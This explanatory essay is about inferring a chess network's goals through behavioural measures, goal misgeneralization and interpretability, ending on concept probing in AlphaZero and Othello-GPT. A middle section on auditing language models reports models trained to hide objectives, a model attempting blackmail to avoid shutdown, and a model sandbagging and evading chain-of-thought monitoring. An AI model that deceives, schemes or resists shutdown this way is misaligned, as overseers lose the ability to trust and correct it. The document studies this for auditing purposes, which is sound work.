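Go players had a similar problem with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played what commentators called slack moves, which gave away points for no obvious reason. In Go, the player with more points wins, and the margin doesn't matter. The slack moves were mistakes if AlphaGo's goal was to maximize territory, but they could be good moves if its goal was to maximize its probability of winning. A player with the second goal should prefer an expected lead of two points with a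 98% chance of winning to an expected lead of ten points with a 95% chance.

AlphaGo's developers had trained its evaluation on the results of games, which supports the second interpretation, that it was playing to win. This is also the more plausible explanation of the game records alone. The records could also fit a program that was playing for territory and tended to waste points, but only if it wasted them when it could still win without them and stopped doing so in close games. Moves can therefore be good evidence for one goal over another, if we assume that a strong player's errors would not happen to serve some other goal so well.

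### Measuring how well a goal fits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's criterion, predictive usefulness, into a number. Their measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among $n$ moves it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta \sum_a \pi(a)\left[\log \pi_\beta(a)-\log\tfrac1n\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(a')}} .$$

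Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the system chooses move $a$, and $U(a)$ is the move's expected worth under the candidate goal. The prediction $\pi_\beta$ is the most random policy that achieves a given average worth, so it assumes nothing about the player beyond the goal and a level of skill. The bracket compares this prediction with a random guess. Taking the maximum over $\beta$ selects the level of skill that fits best, so an unskilled player can still count as goal-directed. It also makes the units of $U$ irrelevant, since doubling $U$ halves the best $\beta$.

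The score is 0 for a player who moves at random and can be at most $\log n$. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right, and one direction leads to cheese. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, which is $\log 2$.

To apply the measure to chess, suppose a position has three legal moves and a network gives them the probabilities in the last column.

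| Move | Win / draw / loss | Worth if a draw counts 0 | Worth if a draw counts ½ | Network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress | 2.2% / 76.3% / 21.5% | 0.022 | 0.404 | 90% |
| Gamble | 10% / 30% / 60% | 0.100 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Blunder | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0 | 0 | 2% |

If a draw counts ½, the best fit is at $\beta\approx12.9$. The predicted probabilities are then about 87.5%, 12% and 0.5%, and the score is 0.70. If a draw counts 0, the best fit is at $\beta\approx-7.9$, which describes a player who mildly avoids winning. The predicted probabilities are then 37%, 20% and 44%, and the score is 0.05. MacDermott and colleagues count consistent avoidance of a goal as goal-directedness too, though they mention that one could give it a negative score. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror images therefore get the same scores as the originals.

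The position is strong evidence against the goal of winning with draws worth nothing. It is much weaker evidence about whether a draw counts ½ or as much as a win. If a draw counts as much as a win, the goal amounts to avoiding losses. The score for that goal is 0.72, and no goal could score noticeably higher with these probabilities. If the position had had only two legal moves, it could not have distinguished any of these goals, because for any two probabilities, some positive or negative $\beta$ fits them exactly.

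The calculation also needs a forecast for each move, which depends on how both players would continue. If the researcher takes the forecasts from a strong engine but the network expects something different, the network's errors of judgement will look like preferences. MacDermott and colleagues handle sequences of decisions by working backwards from the end, but they warn that this may be intractable in large environments. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the computation required grows exponentially when two agents have to reason about each other.

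A high score for a goal also doesn't mean that the system has that goal rather than a wider one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal region while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the score of the best policy for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well. But when they let an algorithm search for a better-fitting goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region and so looked strongly directed at those squares. Similarly, a chess network that always wins by the shortest route could score higher for "win quickly" than for "win".

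A low score is also ambiguous. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze with no cheese, where every mouse scores 0 for seeking cheese, including one that would run to cheese if there were any. More generally, MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the researcher measured. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps take them to different parts of the environment.

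### Goals that match only in training

A system can do well in training while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, and nobody will notice if the intended and unintended goals require the same behaviour there. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when such a system competently pursues the unintended goal in new situations. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Observing the agent on the training levels could not have distinguished "get the coin" from "get to the end", because both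 goals predicted the same behaviour on every one of them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such unintended preferences depend on what a network learned and in what order. They trained 298 agents to find an object in small mazes. Some agents had a single target, such as a red cross, and others had one target and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. Brown and Young then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been targets, and recorded which object it reached first.

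The agents mostly had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, an agent that had learned to find red crosses went for crosses of other colours much more than for other red things.

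Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature helped it in the second stage. Earlier preferences could also prevent new ones from forming. When an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, the second stage mainly strengthened its preference for red, and its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses. Someone who watched either agent collect red crosses in the second stage would have had little reason to suspect either effect.

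Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last training stage. A version given both stages but not their order reached 87.1%, so the order mattered less overall than the individual cases suggest. The agents were small convolutional networks, each trained once with a single algorithm, and the preference for shape probably reflects that architecture. The study therefore gives no direct reason to expect leftover preferences in T82, but it shows that such preferences can persist without affecting performance on the current task and that knowing the training history helps to find them.

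The training data for chess networks are more varied than CoinRun's levels. A network that simply pursued material would often go wrong in training, because games contain many sound sacrifices. The remaining alternatives are goals that agree with winning in nearly all the positions that self-play produces. These goals would favour different moves in strange positions, but the network may also play badly there, which makes it hard to tell an unintended goal from an error. Langosco, Koch and colleagues could recognise an unintended goal because their agent remained good at running and jumping. A chess network that loses a bizarre position with seven queens on the board may just have misplayed it.

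### Too many positions to test

Brown and Young could test every pair of objects, but no one can test every chess position. The computer scientist John Tromp estimates that there are about $4.8\times10^{44}$ legal positions, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around $1.5\times10^{28}$ years. T82 also takes the seven preceding positions as input, so the number of different inputs is even larger.

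Random sampling can show that exceptions are rare, but not that there are none. If a researcher draws a million positions at random and every move fits the goal of winning, they can be 95% confident that the goal fails in fewer than about three positions in a million. That still allows for some $10^{39}$ exceptions. Most of these would never occur in a game, so they may not matter for predicting a tournament, but they do matter for deciding between two goals that differ only in rare positions. Researchers can distinguish candidate goals more efficiently by constructing positions in which the goals require different moves, but only for goals they have thought of.

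Even a complete list of T82's moves would not be enough to determine its goal. Skalse and colleagues describe ambiguities that remain with unlimited data, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe ambiguities that remain with perfect knowledge of the policy.

### What internal evidence would have to add

In the fortress example, the moves do not show whether the network gives weight to draws or underestimates the gamble. Finding an internal estimate of the gamble's winning chances would help. If the estimate was about 10% and the network still chose the fortress, underestimation could not be the explanation. A researcher could then raise the estimate, keeping the chance of a draw at 30%, and see when the choice changed. If draws are worth nothing, the network should switch to the gamble once the estimate passes 2.2%. If they are worth half a win, it should switch at about 25%, and if they are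 worth as much as a win, at about 49%. A list of moves cannot provide this test, which requires changing the network's estimate without changing the position.

The test works only if the network has such an estimate and uses it to choose. T82 might instead recognise fortresses and favour the moves that build them, without comparing any chances. Behaviour is a poor guide to this difference too. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied simulated agents that have to find food and avoid predators. An agent that walks towards food may have planned its route, may be deciding at each step from memory, or may be following a simple rule, and they found it very difficult to tell these apart by watching. But they could use the agent's internal state to predict its position with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They take this as a strong sign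 of planning, although, like other probe results, it does not show that the agent uses the information.

Internal evidence would also have to support predictions about positions that nobody has tested. In CoinRun, a researcher could investigate whether the agent's decisions depend on its representation of the coin or of the end of the level before moving the coin. In a maze-solving network, researchers have changed where the agent goes by editing a few activations. MacDermott and colleagues expect that understanding a network's algorithm could reveal which outcomes it is directed towards, more reliably than behaviour could when conditions change, but in 2024 they considered such methods in their infancy. An explanation of a network's internals has to account for the effects of interventions as well as the moves, which can eliminate goals that the moves alone leave open. Several explanations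 may still fit, so finding one that works would not rule out the others.

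## Why a chess network is harder to read than a program or a language model

To change T82's estimate of the gamble's winning chances, as in the fortress example, a researcher would first have to find it. In an ordinary program, they would look for the named variable that holds the estimate. For a single position, T82 instead computes 737,280 unlabelled numbers in the residual stream (768 on each of 64 squares, after each of 15 layers) and almost 1.5 million unlabelled attention weights.

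### A sorting routine with one exception

Consider a routine that takes a list of four digits and sorts them from largest to smallest, except that it returns the list 1 3 3 7 unchanged. Someone who didn't know about the exception could run all 10,000 possible lists and check each output, or they could read the code:

```python
def routine(a):
    if a == [1, 3, 3, 7]:
        return a
    for i in range(3):
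        for j in range(3 - i):
            if a[j] < a[j + 1]:
                a[j], a[j + 1] = a[j + 1], a[j]
    return a
```

The exception is in the second line. Finding it by testing takes longer, and testing a sample would probably miss it, because a thousand random lists have less than one chance in ten of including 1 3 3 7. With lists of 20 digits, testing every list would take $10^{20}$ runs, while the code would be about as short as before.

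Reading the code can also reveal something no test could. If the routine sorted from smallest to largest, the exception would have no effect, because 1 3 3 7 is already in that order. All 10,000 tests would pass, and only the code would show that somebody had singled out this list. On Dennett's view the two routines would then have the same goal, but a realist could still ask what the extra line was for.

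We can read this program because people designed every level of its code for other people to understand. The inventors of the language chose what `if` means, and the programmer chose to write the exception as a condition. A compiled version would be much harder to follow, but it would still consist of instructions that a manual explains.

Trained weights have no such level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Even on a simple task, a network can learn an unfamiliar method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, where a person would add and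 carry. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

People designed T82's architecture, but its parts need not correspond to steps in its reasoning. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, just as single neurons do. If someone trained a network to imitate the sorting routine, the exception might depend on small contributions from thousands of weights, with no single place where a reader could find it.

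### The circularity argument

A researcher who wants to read a network therefore has to find useful abstractions without help from a designer. One argument holds that this is circular when the aim is to infer a goal:

1. A goal is a short description, so inferring one from a network's internals requires discarding most of the detail.
2. Which details are irrelevant depends on the goal.
3. Researchers usually simplify a network by looking for a circuit, a set of components that together perform some task, and they usually start from a task they already know.

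If all this is right, a researcher needs to know the goal before they can infer it.

The first premise is hard to deny for a network with about 100 million weights. But the researcher doesn't have to explain every part of the network. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical aim. Someone who wants to know how much T82 values a draw can ignore how it detects pins if they can find and change the estimates that matter in the fortress position.

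The second premise is only partly true. If replacing an activation never changes the probability of any move, that activation doesn't affect the network's choices, whatever its goal is. This standard doesn't presuppose a goal, but it applies to every possible position, and in practice the researcher has to choose which positions to test. In the sorting routine, the exception changes the output for one list in 10,000. Someone who deleted each line in turn, tried a few hundred lists and kept only the lines that mattered would probably discard the one line that distinguishes this routine from ordinary sorting.

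Choosing positions more cleverly can reintroduce an assumption about the network's goal. Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles like the knight sacrifice, where one move wins and the network finds it. This choice suits a study of how T82 solves puzzles, but it assumes that solving them is the behaviour to explain. A slight preference for keeping the queen might have no visible effect in such positions.

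The third premise describes a common practice, but not a necessary one. In a well-known early circuit study, for instance, researchers already knew that their language model could identify the indirect object of a sentence and looked for the components responsible. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this kind of work, which looks for components that fill a given role, from reverse engineering, which divides the network into parts and then tries to work out what each part does. Lin and colleagues' sparse decomposition of BT4 is closer to reverse engineering. So is part of an earlier paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, which used matrix factorisation to look for concepts without predefined labels, as *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) recounts.

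Starting without a task still leaves some assumptions in place. Sharkey and colleagues warn that current methods for dividing a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. A sparse dictionary is trained to reproduce activations with few active features, so a goal that matters in only a handful of positions may not get its own feature.

### Starting without the goal

Researchers don't have to infer all of a chess network's abstractions, because some come from the game itself. T82's tokens are squares, so researchers know where information about h4 enters the network and which squares determine a move's score. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) relies on this layout to study activations and attention on particular squares. It uses a version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned to take only the current position as input, which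 makes it easier to construct altered positions for patching.

The board also seems to be a natural abstraction for networks that never receive one as input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes work by Adam Karvonen on Chess-GPT, a language model trained only on written move lists. Karvonen found that the model represents the board and uses that representation in its computations.

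The rules of chess define the pieces, the legal moves and the possible results, but they don't explain why one quiet move is better than another. By the middle layers, the 768 numbers for the square h4 include information from many other squares. Monroe and colleagues observe that modern engines' behaviour remains opaque even to experts. Researchers therefore have good abstractions for the network's input and for how a game ends, but far fewer for what happens in between.

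Researchers can fill some of that gap by working in rounds. Suppose they first guess that a network plays for material. They can then examine related features, such as those that respond to possible captures. If the guess is right, deleting these features should change the network's choices. If the network keeps making the same sacrifices and quiet moves, the guess is probably wrong, and the researchers can look for other activations that matter in those positions. Sharkey and colleagues recommend this procedure, in which researchers respond to a failed hypothesis by improving either the hypothesis or the way they divided the network into parts.

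The first guess has to be testable but doesn't have to be correct. Researchers risk stopping at a guess just because it has passed every test they happened to run. For example, someone who guesses that the sorting routine "sorts from largest to smallest" and tries a thousand random lists will most likely stop there.

Causal tests such as patching can locate important information before anyone has a guess about what it means, but someone still has to interpret it. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, patching picked out h4 without any prior label for the activations there. Jenner and colleagues then had to know the winning line to conclude that these activations concerned the rook's later move.

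These replies show that a researcher need not already know the goal, but the researcher still needs a testable guess about it and positions that would expose the guess if it were wrong. Both are harder to find in chess than in language.

### Reading a language model through its words

Like T82, a language model is a trained network whose weights don't resemble source code, but its output is text. Anyone who can read can judge whether a sentence plausibly continues a paragraph, whereas few people can judge whether a move is plausible for a player rated 1500. Someone studying T82 can use an engine to score a move, but the score doesn't show what the move is for.

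The difference is larger inside the network. The logit lens gives a list of words at each layer of a language model, but at each layer of Leela it gives probabilities for moves. A word can name an intermediate idea that leads to the answer, while a move from layer 12 is just another possible answer. However, moves can be tested by playing games. Sandmann and colleagues gave each depth an Elo rating by having the policies from the input and all 15 layers play one another, using 200 opening positions per pairing.

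Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, improved on the logit lens in a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The logit lens assumes that a direction in the activations means the same thing in every layer. Their Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers. For layer $\ell$ it uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

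where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at word position $t$. The matrix describes how a small change in that vector would alter the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$, averaged over positions and 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's output head gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

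When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on this list in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the correct new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

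They also tested whether the word-like part of a representation matters more than the rest. For 90 questions, they used a probe to find a direction for the intermediate idea, then split that direction into two parts: one that a few word directions could reproduce, and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they kept the remainder from influencing the word directions in later layers, swapping it succeeded in only 6% of cases.

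This is strong evidence that language models do some of their reasoning in a form that researchers can read as words, though it doesn't hold for everything they do. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model reading a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

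Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may have this role because producing words is the only way a language model can act. They predict that models that can generate images might develop a visual counterpart. By the same reasoning, a chess network might keep its intermediate results in a form close to moves. A Jacobian lens built for Leela might show which moves each activation makes more likely. It would have no output for a reason such as "because a draw is good enough", since T82 can't output reasons.

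### Labelling features

Researchers often label a language model's features by reading the passages in which each feature is most active. In chess, somebody has to look at board positions and recognise what they have in common. Lin and colleagues examined the squares on which each feature was most active and asked three players, with ratings from above 1000 to above 2100, to score features from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity. The players compared transcoder features, attention features and ordinary neurons without knowing which method had produced each one.

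A label can also rely on a judgement that the rules of chess don't define. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated one attention head in a five-million-parameter version of Maia-3 and found that the head suppresses "aimless" knight moves. A chess player will know roughly what "aimless" means, but a program can't check for it without a definition.

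Where a definition exists, chess has the advantage. "Enemy pieces that a pawn can capture" is a rule that a few lines of code can apply to any number of positions, which is how Lin and colleagues calculated precision and recall. A label such as "sarcasm" for a language model's feature has no equally exact test. It is therefore harder to propose a label in chess but often easier to find out that it is wrong. (The next section considers how often the features match concepts that players already use.)

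### Asking the model, and auditing it

People can also ask a language model what it is trying to do, but the answer may be false. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to hide its objective so that they could test other ways of finding it. They first taught the model that reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or replies that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to satisfy those biases and conceal this from users. They then used it to test auditing methods that rely only on a model's replies and methods that examine its internals.

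Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to this model just as it began to answer recipe requests, questions about itself, and unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 for all three. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the ordinary logit lens did not show them for the recipes or the arithmetic.

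Even a sum would have given a useful clue to a researcher who knew nothing about the objective. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew which two words to count, and an auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat". The comparison also shows only that the information was present. It doesn't test whether that information caused the model to add chocolate to its recipes.

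Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. At first many readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

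| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| The model completes many replies that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model write more text in unusual circumstances and do not use its activations. Tools that use internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

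Sheshadri and colleagues found that part of the problem was the investigator, which sometimes underused a tool or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess, so the results don't show that the internals lacked the answer. The results suggest that much of the advantage of auditing a language model comes from being able to make it write. A researcher can give T82 many unusual positions but gets only moves and forecasts in return.

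### When words mislead

A model's words can give too favourable a picture of what it would do elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, it called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

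In another experiment, they made the same model begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier ranked lower. The model then argued for that option 88% of the time, while the lens showed the word "BUT" immediately after the choice. The written argument was no evidence of the model's earlier preference. However, the lens can directly identify only ideas that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might bypass word-like representations.

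Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is another source of evidence, but it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught.

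These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text, and its other tests indicated that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

T82 doesn't output explanations of its moves, so a researcher doesn't have to worry about false ones. Its training also didn't reward it for appearing to have a different goal.

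### Which parts are harder

Forming a first hypothesis about a chess network is much harder than forming one about a language model. A researcher can't ask T82 anything, must be good at chess to interpret what they find, and has no list of words to suggest what a group of activations might mean.

Testing a hypothesis can be easier with a chess network. The rules determine which moves are legal and which final positions are wins, and T82's input includes everything about the position that a player is allowed to use. T82 is also several hundred times smaller than the models in AuditBench.

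Whether a chess network is harder to read than a language model depends on the goal. If the chess network's goal concerns only the result of the game, a researcher can list the candidates in advance and distinguish them with positions like the fortress. A language model's hidden objective could be almost anything, and finding it may depend on a revealing word happening to appear. But if the chess network has an unexpected goal about how the game goes, such as winning with its queen still on the board, the goal is much harder to identify without words. If a lens favours queen moves, the network may have a goal of keeping its queen, or the queen may simply have the best moves in that position.

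## Finding units of meaning inside the network

A chess network outputs no words, but researchers can do a supervised search, probing it for a list of concepts that chess players have already named, such as "fork", "passed pawn" and "king safety". In an unsupervised search, they find recurring patterns in the activations and then try to name them.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, ran a supervised search of AlphaZero. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to each position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation combines scores for features such as material, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including rules for forks, pins and pawn formations.

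The network had 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. For every concept, every layer and many stages of training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear probe $w^\top z+b$. For concepts that take a range of values, they did so by minimising what is essentially

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 ,$$

where $z_n$ holds the layer's activations for position $n$, and $c_n$ is the concept's true value there. The last term makes the probe rely on few activations, which limits how much it can work out for itself. They scored each probe on new positions by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. They also fitted probes to the network's input. If a probe does better on a layer than on the input, the network has done some of the work of computing the concept.

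Many concepts passed this test. From step 64,000 of a million training steps, probes on the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Before step 16,000, they found very little. Many other concepts became more predictable from around step 32,000, when the network's opening play was also changing quickly. A second training run developed similarly.

Different concepts were also easiest to predict at different layers. The opponent's threats of mate in one became gradually easier to predict through the layers, which suggests some look-ahead (discussed in a later section). Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance were easiest to predict in an early layer and much harder in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

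To see how concepts relate to the value head's output $v$, they fitted the formula

$$\hat v=\tanh(w^\top c+b),$$

where $c$ holds the player's lead in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about step 128,000, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with broader Stockfish scores. Material began to predict the output at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility did so from about step 32,000.

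Kramnik's impressions broadly fit this order. Before he saw the other results, he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 32,000 was better than the one from step 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better, and that the version from step 64,000 improved most in king safety.

Players with extra material usually win, so none of this means that AlphaZero's goal is partly to collect pieces. The weights are also averages over many positions, so they don't show how the network evaluates a particular sacrifice.

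The probes failed on some concepts, especially ones that involve pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be partly due to the method, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the penalty discourages a probe from using many activations. Among the probes' worst predictions of Stockfish's score, 12 were too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search looks further ahead in such positions. AlphaZero's search doesn't adjust its depth in this way, so it is more useful for its network to account for the next capture.

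McGrath and colleagues also tried an unsupervised method, matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations on each square as a sum of 36 recurring patterns per layer. One pattern marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally, up to three squares away in the first layer and further in later layers. Another counted the enemy pieces that could move to a square. The researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

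None of these results shows that AlphaZero uses the concepts. Testing whether it does is difficult because chess concepts are hard to vary one at a time. For example, if a queen shields its own king from attack, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

AlphaZero learned without human games, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2021, is one possible explanation for the overlap. It holds that most details of a system don't affect anything far away from it, and that a short summary captures the ones that do. For example, the position of each gas molecule in a balloon soon stops mattering, but the temperature and pressure continue to matter. Learners that have to predict the same world, whether people or neural networks,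 should therefore arrive at many of the same summaries.

In chess, "far away" can mean many moves later. A knight's exact square may not matter in twenty moves, but being a knight ahead probably still will. Material is therefore a good candidate for a natural abstraction, and it was the first of the broad concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluations.

The similarity between the two training runs also fits the hypothesis, but networks with similar concepts can still choose different moves. McGrath and colleagues compared how four separately trained versions of AlphaZero replied to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two gave about 90% of the probability to a knight move, and the other two gave more than 85% to a pawn move. Chess theorists consider the two moves about equally good.

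The evidence supports only a modest version of the hypothesis, that a self-taught network will rediscover some human concepts. McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from human chess knowledge and their positions from human games, so they could find overlap with human concepts but could not measure what lay outside it. AlphaZero also receives the board as pieces on squares, much as people see it. Human concepts may therefore not be enough to describe the network, and an unexpected goal might involve the concepts that people lack.

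### How labels determine what a probe finds

A probe can also miss a concept because the researcher has described it in the wrong terms. A clear example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

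Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised the games, they trained another version after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. That version made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

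Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the model's activations. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly less often than on a model with random weights. A two-layer probe was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the random model. The model seemed to represent the board, but in a complicated form.

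*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Neel Nanda found a simpler explanation. He noticed a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black and White take turns, so the neuron was detecting an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for linear probes that labelled squares by colour.

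A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when

$$m\,p = 1 .$$

A linear probe can only add up multiples of $m$ and $p$, and no such sum gives their product. If all four combinations are equally common, the product isn't correlated with $m$ or $p$. A two-layer probe can compute the product, and Li and colleagues' successful probe probably did. When Nanda trained a linear probe on only the odd-numbered moves, $p$ no longer varied, and the probe predicted the colour labels almost perfectly.

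Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses this representation. They changed the ownership of one disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it.

But the board did not explain everything the model did. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. It may use a second, simpler method when the board is nearly full. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Linear probes could read the board in a one-layer version, but the model did not use that information to choose its next move, whereas a four-layer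 version did.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. This adds some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, though all seven were transformers.

A similar mistake is easy to make in chess. Leela always receives the board from the perspective of the side to move, so a probe for "White is winning" might detect almost nothing even though a probe for "the side to move is winning" could work well. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

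### Concepts that people had not named

An unsupervised search can find concepts that aren't on anyone's list. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes how Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not already have. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in a layer's activations, and looked for the sparsest direction that satisfied a set of constraints:

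$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z^{+} > v^\top z^{-}$$

for every chosen pair of examples, where $z^+$ comes from a position that shows the concept and $z^-$ from one that doesn't. They were most interested in concepts that motivate a plan over several moves, so they also used the lines of play in AlphaZero's search tree.

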